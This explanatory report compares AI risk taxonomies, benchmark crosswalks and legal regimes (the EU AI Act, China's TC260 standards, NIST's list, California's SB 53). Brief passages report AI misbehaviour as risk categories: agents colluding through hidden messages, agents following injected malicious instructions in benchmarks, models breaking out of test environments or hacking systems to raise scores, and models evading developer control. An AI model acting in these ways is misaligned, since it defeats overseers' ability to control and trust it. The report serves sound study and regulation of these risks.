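In one of Hammond's examples, some driving models had learned American conventions for yielding to emergency vehicles and others had learned Indian ones. They blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios when driving together, although they all had the same objective of clearing the road. Neither "AI pursuing its own goals" nor "lack of capability or robustness" describes this failure well, because the models weren't pursuing goals of their own and each might have driven well among models that had learned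 the same conventions. The subdomain also covers agents that compete destructively and agents that collude, for example by hiding messages in ordinary text. Multi-agent risks easily pass the test for a split because an evaluator who tests one agent at a time can't find any of these failures.

### Which risks are rare

Slattery and colleagues count the entries and source documents under each subdomain. The MIT AI Risk Repository team also had a language model rate about 1,000 documents in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, bills and policies, by how well they cover each subdomain. The table compares the 2025 shares with the five most and five least covered subdomains in AGORA.

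| Subdomain | Share of entries | Share of source documents | Place in AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | under 1% | 3% | five least covered |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 5% | five least covered |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 1% | 16% | neither |
| Unequal performance across groups | 1% | 17% | neither |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% | neither |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 2% | 35% | five least covered |
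| Environmental harm | 4% | 38% | five least covered |
| Power centralization | 4% | 41% | five least covered |
| Governance failure | 4% | 30% | five most covered |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 56% | five most covered |

The share of documents that mention a risk is a better measure of attention than the share of entries, because it doesn't depend on how finely each source splits the risk. Toxic content, for instance, has more entries than unfair discrimination (8% against 6%) but appears in only about half as many documents (33% against 63%). The share of documents probably still understates attention to new or specialized risks, because the researchers excluded most papers about a single type of risk.

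AI welfare and multi-agent risks are rare in both collections. More than a third of the frameworks discuss power centralization, environmental harm and the devaluation of human work, but few AGORA documents do. This gap may reflect the makeup of AGORA more than the priorities of lawmakers in general, since most of its documents are American government proposals. The language model also tended to classify a risk as covered when a document merely used the vocabulary of governance, which may explain why governance failure ranks so high.

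Reporting coverage only by the seven domains would have hidden most of this variation. The five least covered subdomains all belong to two domains, "socioeconomic and environmental harms" and "AI system safety", which also contain three of the five most covered subdomains. An average for either domain would probably look unremarkable.

### Risks that developers, researchers and reporters describe

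Rao and colleagues used the seven domains to compare the repository with the AI Incident Database and with model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models. The database had 869 incidents, mostly from news reports. The model cards came from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2024. Of 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks or limitations, but 54,448 of these contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template blank. GPT-4o extracted 37,401 mentions of risk from the rest. Removing duplicates left a catalog of 2,863 risks.

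The comparison used all 37,401 mentions. Bias and toxicity accounted for 44% of mentions and 27% of incidents, while system failures accounted for 37% of mentions and 24% of incidents. The table shows four other domains.

| Domain | Model cards | Repository | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
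| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both neglect malicious use. This is convincing for developers, but researchers' 17% is close to the 22% of incidents. The percentages are also based on different units. A framework may need only one entry for fraud, while every reported scam can be a new incident. And since developers often copy risk sections from one model card to another, a single paragraph about bias can be counted thousands of times.

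When privacy and security are counted as one domain, researchers seem to worry about them somewhat too much compared with their share of incidents. The subdomains show that the excess comes entirely from attacks on AI systems, which make up about 6% of the repository's entries but only 1% of incidents. Compromised privacy makes up about 6% of entries and 7% of incidents. Victims may also be slower to report attacks, which could explain part of the gap.

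AIAAIC, another collection of incidents, has a much finer scheme. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains more than 2,200 incidents covered by the media, and that a related taxonomy divides harms into nine categories and 69 subcategories. The taxonomy's makers wanted the general public to understand it, and included physical and psychological harm as categories. The MIT scheme has no domain for bodily injury. When a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers, Rao and colleagues counted the incident under AI system safety, which describes the failure, whereas AIAAIC's categories describe the harm to the workers.

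The AIAAIC harm taxonomy's extra detail doesn't make it broader. When Slattery and colleagues coded it as one of their sources, they found risks from six of their seven domains but none from the seventh, AI system safety. A system failure is a cause of harm, so a list of harms has no obvious place for it.

### Crosswalks and how they fail

A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. It works in both directions if every category has an exact counterpart, and only from the finer taxonomy to the coarser one if one refines the other. Most pairs of taxonomies meet neither condition. Mapping MLCommons' 12 AILuminate hazards to the MIT subdomains, for example, raises three problems.

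| Problem | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One category has several targets | "Nonviolent crimes" includes fraud, hacking and arson, which belong in different MIT subdomains | Nobody can assign its score to any one of them |
| Two categories partly overlap | The MIT subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons includes hacking, but also nerve agents, which MLCommons counts as "indiscriminate weapons" | Neither category's score is a substitute for the other's |
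| A category has no target | No AILuminate hazard corresponds to environmental harm | The cell stays empty, or someone fills it with a poor match |

The size of the third problem depends on the level at which categories are compared. Slattery and colleagues coded an early version of MLCommons' benchmark and found risks from six of the seven domains, but from only six of the 24 subdomains. A crosswalk would therefore leave only one domain unmatched, but 18 subdomains.

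A poor match between categories can mislead readers more than an empty cell. Rao and colleagues also sorted the risks from model cards with a DeepMind taxonomy that has no category for system failures. Risks with no clear category went under "representation and toxicity", which made up over 62% of the total, compared with 44% for the corresponding category in the MIT scheme. Someone who saw only the DeepMind version might conclude that developers write about little except bias and offensive content.

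One-to-many links cause problems even when both schemes cover the same risks. Suppose a developer reports that a model refused 90 of 100 requests in its "violence and self-harm" category, and a regulator requires a refusal rate of at least 85% for violence and for self-harm separately. If 60 of the requests concerned violence and 40 concerned self-harm, the combined result doesn't show whether the model meets both requirements, because the ten failures could be divided between the two categories in several ways.

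| Failures on violence | Failures on self-harm | Refusal rate for violence | Refusal rate for self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 83% | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 92% | 88% |
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 75% |

The model meets the regulator's standard in the middle row and misses it in the other two. In general, if *F* of *n* requests fail and *s* requests concern self-harm, the number of self-harm failures lies between max(0, *F* − (*n* − *s*)) and min(*F*, *s*). If the developer hasn't published *s*, readers can't calculate even these limits. With only ten self-harm requests, the self-harm refusal rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Copying the 90% into both of the regulator's categories would assume that the model refuses both kinds of request at the same rate, when the regulator wants to find out whether it does.

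### Why GuardZoo's makers relabeled everything

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), Mo, Wen and colleagues faced these problems when they combined nine datasets into GuardZoo, a benchmark for guardrails (models that screen what users and chatbots write). They first merged similar categories, such as "violence and physical harm" in one dataset and "violence, aiding and abetting" in another. This left 19 categories. They then merged categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, leaving 15.

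Mo and colleagues found that mapping the old labels directly to the new categories introduced mismatches and noise. Two of the nine sources, with 7,634 of the 32,460 items, had only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, which no crosswalk could convert into 15 categories. The researchers therefore relabeled the whole collection. Three language models from different companies labeled every item independently, and the researchers accepted a label if all three agreed both on whether the item was unsafe and on its categories. This settled 20,133 items. Human annotators decided the other 12,327, or 38%.

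Relabeling allowed an item to have several categories, and 35% of the unsafe items needed more than one. It didn't undo the mergers, though. Hate speech and discrimination may often occur together, but that is a weak reason to merge them, because an insult and a biased decision about a tenant require different tests. Keeping both labels would have let users decide whether to combine the categories.

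The results also show how much a mismatch between taxonomies can lower a guardrail's scores. Without further training, LlamaGuard 3, a guardrail with 8 billion parameters, correctly judged 70% of GuardZoo items as safe or unsafe, but its F1 score for naming the right categories was only 13.8 out of 100. After training on GuardZoo's categories, its safe-or-unsafe accuracy rose to 88% and its category score to 70.4. The much larger rise in the category score suggests that much of the original problem was a difference in vocabulary, although some of the improvement must come from learning about new risks.

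A shared vocabulary wasn't enough, however. Mo and colleagues held two of the nine sources out of training as a further test. These items had the same 15 labels, but the trained guardrail's category score on them was 46.4. The two sources differed from the others in ways relabeling couldn't remove, such as who wrote the messages and why.

### Does splitting fragment the field?

Slattery and colleagues argue that the number of competing taxonomies makes it hard to bring research together. Their complaint is about the number of taxonomies, not the number of categories in each, though critics of splitting can cite it. If ten groups each subdivided the same broad categories, researchers could still compare their results at the broad level. Comparison becomes harder when different groups' categories only partly overlap, which can happen with broad categories too. Slattery and colleagues note that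 frameworks use the word "privacy" for different harms, and readers are less likely to notice such a difference when the headings are the same.

Linking each of 74 frameworks directly to every other would take 74 × 73 / 2 = 2,701 crosswalks. Linking each one to a shared list would take only 74, which is a good argument for a repository. But if the shared list is coarse, translating through it loses distinctions that both frameworks make. Suppose two frameworks each separate chemical weapons from malware. MIT's subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons covers both, so a result about nerve agents in one framework could become a result about malware in the other. The shared list has to be at least as fine as the distinctions people want to preserve, although raters may then find it harder to apply consistently.

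Some apparent fragmentation has little to do with categories. Li, Fung and colleagues ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Random rankings would produce a value at least that high 94% of the time. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, and on ODCV-Bench, which tests whether they break rules to meet a target. However, it was the safest on AgentDojo, which tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

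Li, Fung and colleagues attribute the contradictions to differences in both the risks and the test methods. The four benchmarks vary in both at once, so the study can't separate their effects. However, two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test the same risk, hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all followed the malicious instructions in 100% of AgentDojo's cases and in none of InjecAgent's. A difference in risk category can't explain this. The researchers coded the two benchmarks as having the same kind of scoring and a similar range of tools, but rated AgentDojo's environment as more realistic.

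Ten of the 12 models never failed on InjecAgent, and an eleventh failed once in 50 attempts, so it adds little to the rankings. The perfect failure rates on AgentDojo are also worth checking. Li, Fung and colleagues consider them genuine because the models' order was similar across four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but a scoring error would be similar across workplaces too. If the scale were reversed, for example, Grok 4.20 would be the least safe model on AgentDojo too, and the correlation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench would change from −0.53 to +0.53. There is no direct evidence of such an error. A better experiment would test the same hidden instructions in both environments, and several kinds of risk in one environment.

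People can combine fine labels later but can't take coarse ones apart, which gives splitters a good general reply to the charge of fragmentation. If the developer in the earlier example had reported 55 refusals out of 60 for violence and 35 out of 40 for self-harm, a regulator with a single category covering both could have added the results to get the 90%.

Combining the results of two categories requires their counts, because averaging the two percentages can give a different answer when the categories differ in size. It also requires a rule for items with several labels. If 40 items concern hate speech, 30 concern threats and 15 of these concern both, the combined category has 55 items rather than 70, and the overlap can be found only from the item-level labels. The results must also come from comparable tests. Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time on one of two tests of hidden instructions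 and never on the other, so a combined failure rate of 50% for "prompt injection" would not describe its performance on either test.

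## How legal codes draw the lines

Legal categories carry duties, so where lawmakers draw the lines determines who must test a system and for what. Moving a risk to another category in a risk repository doesn't change what anyone has to do. Under the European Union's AI Act, a lender whose software estimates customers' creditworthiness faces a long list of obligations, but the same entry in the Act exempts software that detects financial fraud. Lawmakers draw these lines by topic, but also by the size of a possible harm, the computing power that went into a model, and the developer's revenue.

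### The AI Act's classes

The AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for.

| Class | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases | Nobody may sell or use such systems |
| High-risk systems | Safety components of medical devices; software that scores borrowers or job applicants | Providers must manage risks, test, document and allow for human oversight |
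| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI |
| Everything else | Spam filters, video games | No specific testing duties |

The high-risk class has two parts. One covers AI in products that already need safety approval. The other covers listed uses in eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential public and private services; law enforcement; migration and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Essential services alone include software that scores borrowers, prices life and health insurance, decides on welfare benefits and ranks emergency calls. These uses need different test items, so the eight areas are headings for finer legal categories. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas by itself, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation.

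A provider whose system has a listed use can still argue that the system isn't high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider must document that judgment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which excludes most credit scoring.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the provider must then evaluate the model for such risks.

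Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The 2024 text also set August 2026 as the start date for duties on the listed high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. A lender's deadline depends on that amendment.

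### What Article 15 leaves to the provider

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The three need different tests. For a credit chatbot, accuracy might mean correctly predicting whether the bank will approve a loan, and robustness might mean giving the same prediction when a customer makes a spelling mistake. Cybersecurity would include resisting instructions hidden in an uploaded payslip.

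Even accuracy alone can be measured in different ways. Suppose the bank approves 900 of 1,000 applicants. A chatbot that tells everyone to expect approval is right 90% of the time but wrong about every applicant the bank turns down. The provider could report 90% accuracy overall or 0% accuracy for rejected applicants. The Act requires the provider to choose metrics and thresholds before testing and to state the chatbot's accuracy in the instructions for use, so buyers can at least see the choice. European standards bodies are supposed to supply more detail.

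Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, argue that these articles assume evaluators can break "accuracy" or "fairness" into measurable criteria, but give little guidance on how. All three work for Eticas, a firm that sells AI audits and keeps most of its own criteria private, so they have a financial interest in this gap. Their worked example, on leaks of personal information, still supports the point. They link such leaks to the part of Article 15 on attacks against confidentiality, and use published results for a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Testers put email addresses into the model's context and then tried to extract them.

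| Condition | Share of trials in which the model disclosed the address |
|---|---|
| No example of disclosure in the prompt | 0% |
| One example | 51% |
| Three examples | 84% |

A provider that ran only the test without examples could report a perfect score and claim to have tested for leaks. Someone also has to decide how bad 51% is. Galdon Clavell and colleagues rate it 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, and give 84% a 5. For a model that recites personal data from its training, they start the worst rating at 30% instead of 60%, because the user in that case doesn't know the data is exposed. The distinction is sensible, but another auditor could set different limits and be just as faithful to Article 15.

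### Four named risks and a search for others

The voluntary Code of Practice gives providers of models with systemic risk a way to show that they comply with the Act. Every signatory must conduct an open-ended search for risks and assess four specified ones: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. The benchmark studies found that public tests cover these four very unevenly.

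To find other systemic risks, a signatory first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then considers the nature of each, such as whether it depends on the model's most advanced capabilities, spreads quickly or would be hard to reverse, and decides which are systemic, guided by the Act's definition. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarizes a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the European market and can spread at scale.

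For each systemic risk that the signatory identifies, it must write scenarios, run state-of-the-art evaluations, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must keep the model off the market or restrict it until the model's safeguards are good enough.

This gives signatories a reason not to search too hard for other systemic risks. Providers have to test for any systemic risk they recognize, so one that overlooks a fifth risk saves that expense, at least until the Commission objects. The four specified risks don't have this problem, because no provider can decide that they are irrelevant.

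### China's 31 types and their minimum test questions

China's rules come closest to setting by law what an evaluation must cover. In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed it with a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Both documents list the same 31 types of safety risk in five groups and set a minimum number of test questions for each type and for the whole question bank.

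| Group | Types | Minimum per type | Minimum for the group | Share of a 2,000-question bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 | 20% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 | 22.5% |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 | 5% |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 | 7% |
| Inaccurate or unreliable content in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 | 2% |
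| Provider's choice | | | 870 | 43.5% |
| Whole bank | 31 | | 2,000 | 100% |

The minimums for the types add up to 1,130, so a provider with the smallest permitted bank can allocate the other 870 questions as it likes. The bank must also cover every language and medium the service supports, and the provider must update it at least monthly.

The division is uneven. Discrimination has nine types, including region of origin and occupation, while a single type covers the promotion of violence, obscenity and pornography. Of the 1,130 questions, 850 concern the first two groups. Several types in those groups are political, such as harming the national image. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* describes the enforcement of some of these as censorship, so a high score on them isn't necessarily a sign of safety as most evaluators outside China would define it.

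Four of the 31 types are residual categories, such as "other types of discriminatory content", and each needs its own questions. Weapons have no type of their own. Under TC260-003, providers should pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people, copy itself, or help create biological or chemical weapons, but the document sets no minimum number of questions on these risks. The main requirements of the 2025 standard omit that passage.

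To pass, a provider must draw at least 1,000 questions at random from its bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 types of risk. The 90% threshold applies to the answers as a whole, not to each type, so a model could give unacceptable answers to all 100 questions on commercial violations and still score about 95% if it answered everything else acceptably. With the smallest permitted bank, the sample would contain about 25 questions on each type in the first two groups and about ten on each of the others. Even if the model answered all ten acceptably, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for that type would be 26%. The law requires 100% nominal coverage, but effective coverage may be very low for anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about each type.

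The standard also tests whether a model refuses too little or too much. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with 20 for each type in the first two groups. A third has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, customs, gender and health. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the second bank and at most 5% of a sample from the third.

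Both documents are less binding than these numbers suggest. TC260-003 makes coverage of all 31 types compulsory but only recommends the question counts, and missing a recommendation doesn't affect the overall result. The 2025 standard is itself only recommended, as its code "GB/T" indicates. Its main text requires the 90% pass rate, but the list of risks and the question counts are in appendices labeled "for reference". CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are. But the standard supports the official filing and registration of AI services, so a company that ignores it may have trouble getting its service approved.

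The same list determines which data a company may train on. A provider must reject a data source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content in any of the first four groups. The last group, inaccurate and unreliable content, doesn't count toward the 5%.

### Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, sorts risks by where they come from. Inherent risks come from models, algorithms, data, or computing facilities, and the framework divides them into 17 kinds. Application risks arise when people use AI, and now have separate subclasses for agents and for robots and other AI with a physical body. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment, and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

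The committee has revised the framework every year. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the 2025 version refined the categories and introduced principles for grading risks. Version 3.0 grades risks by the setting in which a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), explained the new subclasses by saying that agents' online actions can now have physical effects. Wen added that the framework is not compulsory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick.

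Some of the new categories overlap with older ones. The framework's inherent risks include models breaking out of a test environment and hacking real systems to improve their scores, which it classes as behavior that departs from expectations. Its application risks include agents launching cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. Tampering with an agent's memory appears under both data poisoning and agent risks. The overlap matters little in a guide to possible dangers, but it would cause trouble if each category had a set number of test questions.

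The 31 types in China's generative AI standard describe harmful content, so they might not cover an agent that deletes a customer's files while writing polite messages. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a center under China's internet regulator, acknowledged such gaps in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Wang called for regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check how well safety guardrails work.

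### NIST's 12 risks and California's threshold

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a list of 12 risks of generative AI in July 2024, as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risks:

- information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- confabulation, or stating false things confidently
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
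- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying on AI too much
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning risks from third-party parts

The list is voluntary and comes with suggested actions but no required tests. Galdon Clavell and colleagues were still mapping their categories to it in July 2026. The list may change, because the White House's AI Action Plan recommended in July 2025 that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its general framework. The same change to the list would affect at least three of its 12 risks: information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias.

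California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but much narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

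The law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but they choose the tests themselves. They can owe up to $1 million for each violation.

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The duties under the two regimes still overlap enough that METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on both the European Code and SB 53 for a single sample framework.

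SB 53 and NIST's list both include weapons of mass destruction, but otherwise they differ greatly. SB 53 covers models that evade control, which NIST's list doesn't, and leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which NIST's list includes. SB 53's definition of a catastrophe depends on severity as well as topic, which produces odd results near the threshold. If an AI acting alone stole $200,000 from each of 10,000 people, the total would be $2 billion, but it would count as a catastrophe only if the thefts were a single incident.

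### How AIR 2024 compared laws and company policies

AIR 2024 compares eight government policies (two from the EU, one from the United States and five from China) with 16 policies that nine AI companies set for their users. The researchers read every line, extracted each explicit mention of a risk, and gave the same name to risks that different documents worded differently. They didn't use language models, to avoid invented entries. They then grouped the resulting 314 leaf categories into the taxonomy's three broader levels.

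For example, OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without professional review, while Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of professions, including accounting. The researchers recorded legal, medical and financial advice as shared categories and accounting as a category found only in Google's policy.

They compared the government texts using the 45 third-level categories. The EU's texts mentioned 23 of them, but the AI Act set mandatory requirements for only seven. The others appeared in places such as the Act's preamble, which explains its purposes without creating duties. China's texts also mentioned 23, often in more detail, such as the unauthorized use of a person's image. The paper gives two different counts for the United States, 20 and 16. Its American source was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump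 revoked in January 2025.

The researchers conclude that governments regulate fewer categories of risk than companies prohibit, and so may have room to add requirements without burdening some companies. The comparison favors companies because the researchers left out the policies of Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI for being too general. A company can also add a line to its terms of use with little burden on itself, because the line restricts its customers, whereas a category in a law may require the company itself to run tests.

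The finding about detail is more convincing. Two documents can share a broad category but agree on few of the details. All the company policies mention harassment, but none covers more than six of its 11 narrower categories. Documents can also cover the same topic but attach different consequences to it. AIR 2024 describes manipulative techniques and automated decision-making as high-risk categories under the AI Act, but the Act prohibits harmful manipulation outright and permits many automated decisions subject to safeguards.

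### A chatbot that gives credit advice

Suppose a bank offers the public a chatbot that asks about income and debts, estimates which loans a customer could get, and suggests how to improve their chances. AIR 2024 classifies this as "advice in heavily regulated industries", a category it finds in the policies of all three jurisdictions, though the legal consequences differ between them.

| | What decides the chatbot's class | Tests that the text specifies | What the provider decides |
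|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Whether it evaluates a person's creditworthiness | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, without numbers | Metrics, thresholds and test items |
| China | Whether it offers generated content to the public | At least 2,000 questions, including 40 on inaccurate and unreliable content | The wording of the questions and the use of the other 870 |
| United States (NIST and SB 53) | Nothing in either text depends on credit advice | None | Whether to test at all |

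In Europe, a small change in design can move the chatbot from one class to another. If it only explains what an interest rate is, the bank mainly has to tell customers that they are talking to an AI. If it uses a customer's income and debts to estimate their chances of getting a loan, it probably counts as evaluating creditworthiness, which makes it a high-risk system. The bank would then also have to assess the chatbot's effects on customers' fundamental rights before using it. The Code's four risks are for the provider of the underlying model to address, and none has much to do with loans.

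China's 2025 standard, unlike TC260-003, names financial information services among the sensitive services in its last group of risks. The 40 questions on inaccurate and unreliable content come closest to covering bad credit advice, but they make up only 2% of the smallest permitted question bank, so a chatbot that got all 40 wrong could still score 98%. The 450 questions on discrimination might detect insulting remarks about people from a particular region, but the provider isn't required to check whether the chatbot gives those people worse loan estimates. If the chatbot is a specialized model that isn't meant to discuss Chinese history, the provider can leave history out of the questions the chatbot should answer, but must include it in the questions the chatbot should refuse.

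AIR 2024 compared the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu with China's 2023 rules on generative AI and found that the policies lacked only two categories, one of which was advice in regulated industries. The companies' disclaimers instead made users responsible for relying on the answers.

In the United States, the bank could use NIST's list to plan tests for confabulation, bias, privacy and overreliance, but it doesn't have to. SB 53 doesn't cover the advice itself, because the harm to a customer who takes out a bad loan is far below its thresholds. The bank's duties come from older credit law, which prohibits discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down. A list of AI laws would therefore misrepresent how the country regulates this chatbot.

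### Broad duties and narrow lists

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometers per hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. China's question counts are rules in this sense, and Article 15 is closer to a standard.

Broad wording adapts better to new risks. The European Code's procedure can cover a systemic risk that nobody had thought of when it was written. China's list of 31 types didn't change between 2024 and 2025, although AI agents became much more capable. The monthly updates add questions but no new types. The framework does get new categories, but they have no question counts.

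Broad wording also allows superficial testing, as the 0% disclosure rate for GPT-4 illustrates. It also makes compliance difficult for willing providers. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that the regulations they studied describe the structure of a risk assessment in detail but give too little guidance on carrying one out. A company may not learn that its tests were inadequate until a regulator says so.

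With a narrow list, an inspector can count the questions on each type, and a small company knows how many to write. But the provider writes the questions itself. The 2025 standard defines a test bank as questions that can cause the model to produce risky outputs. This rules out harmless questions, but a provider can still choose the mildest ones that qualify and train its model on similar ones. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese institute that helped draft Framework 3.0, described a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators, in a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that 央广网 republished. This system would help most if the outsiders used questions the company had never seen.

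Requiring a 90% pass rate for every type would prevent a model from passing the Chinese scheme while failing a whole group, but it would be unworkable with the present number of questions. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers 95% of the time on all 31 types, and the sample has 25 questions on each of the 17 larger types and ten on each of the other 14. The model has about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on every type, because a few unlucky answers are enough to fail a small type. With 200 questions per type, or 6,200 in all, the chance rises to about 96%.

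Regulators could instead keep the pooled pass mark for most types and set separate pass marks, with many more questions, for the few types where failures would do the most harm. The European Code already singles out four risks in roughly this way, but lets the provider decide how many questions to use.

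## What coarse and fine schemes each miss

A regulator can set a pass mark only for a risk that somebody has listed. Evaluators miss some risks with either a coarse or a fine list, but the risks they miss tend to differ between the two.

A coarse scheme usually leaves gaps inside a category. Evaluators may have hundreds of test items on "illegal activities" but none on cruelty to animals, or a good average score may hide very bad results in one part of the category. These gaps are fairly easy to find, because someone only has to divide the category and count what falls in each part.

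### Harms that fall between categories

A fine scheme divides risks into more categories, and its tests can miss a harm that spans several of them. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a list of retirement homes in a town, then for a reassuring phone script in the style of a bank's security team, and finally for simple instructions on moving savings to a new account. Evaluators who test privacy, impersonation and financial advice separately might accept all three answers, even though together they give a swindler most of what he needs. Someone writing test items for a broad "fraud and deception" category might not think of this sequence either, but would have no reason to test only impersonation.

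Most benchmarks can't detect harms that build up over several messages. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* covers 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 143 (68%) rely on single exchanges with a model.

Engineers know this problem from accidents. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) mentions the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. It also describes the nuclear plant at Browns Ferry, Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. An inspector who checked each cooling system separately could have passed every one.

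Scores for separate categories have the same limitation. Suppose a disaster requires an AI agent to make three minor mistakes in one task, and tests find each mistake in 10% of tasks. If the mistakes are independent, all three occur together in one task in 1,000. If a single cause, such as a misleading document, produces all three, they occur together in one task in ten. The three category scores are the same in both cases.

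### When nothing on the list fits

No scheme contains a test for a risk that its authors didn't foresee. After such a risk appears, people using a coarse scheme can usually find a heading for it, since "loss of control" could cover almost any misbehavior by an AI agent. People using a fine scheme are more likely to find that nothing fits, and they put the case under "other" or force it into the nearest category. The coarse scheme is more convenient, but the misfit in the fine one is useful information if someone records it.

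Biologists call a residual category a wastebasket taxon when it holds organisms that don't belong anywhere else. Zoologists long used the order Insectivora this way, for insect-eating mammals with no obvious relatives. Moles, shrews and hedgehogs turned out to belong together, but tenrecs, golden moles and elephant shrews are more closely related to elephants. In 2022, entomologists split the catch-all wasp family Pteromalidae into 24 families.

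The members of a wastebasket taxon may have little in common except that they lack the features of the other groups. A failure rate for "other" is nearly meaningless for the same reason. If a model fails on 12% of the items in that category, nobody can tell from that figure what it is bad at, and next year's items may cover entirely different risks.

Residual categories are also much better for sorting past cases than for planning tests. China's standard for generative AI requires test questions on "other types of discriminatory content". To write one, an employee first has to think of a particular type, such as discrimination against left-handed people, which could then be added to the list.

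The size of the residual category can show when a scheme for classifying incident reports may need a new category. Suppose the staff of a database classify 200 incidents every quarter and normally put 5% of them, or about ten, under "other". One quarter they put 14 there. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, a count at least that high would happen by chance about 13% of the time, so they can wait. The next quarter they put 24 there, and a count that high would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 quarters. Either the incidents have changed or the staff are classifying them differently, so they should reread the 24 reports. If 15 concern agents that used someone else's passwords, the scheme needs a new category. If the 24 have nothing in common, a new category would be no more informative than "other".

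The staff should track the share of incidents filed under "other" rather than the number, which also rises when the database grows. A small "other" category doesn't prove that the scheme fits. When Rao and colleagues sorted developers' risk descriptions with a taxonomy that had no place for system failures, the unclear cases went under "representation and toxicity", so checking the size of "other" would not have revealed them.

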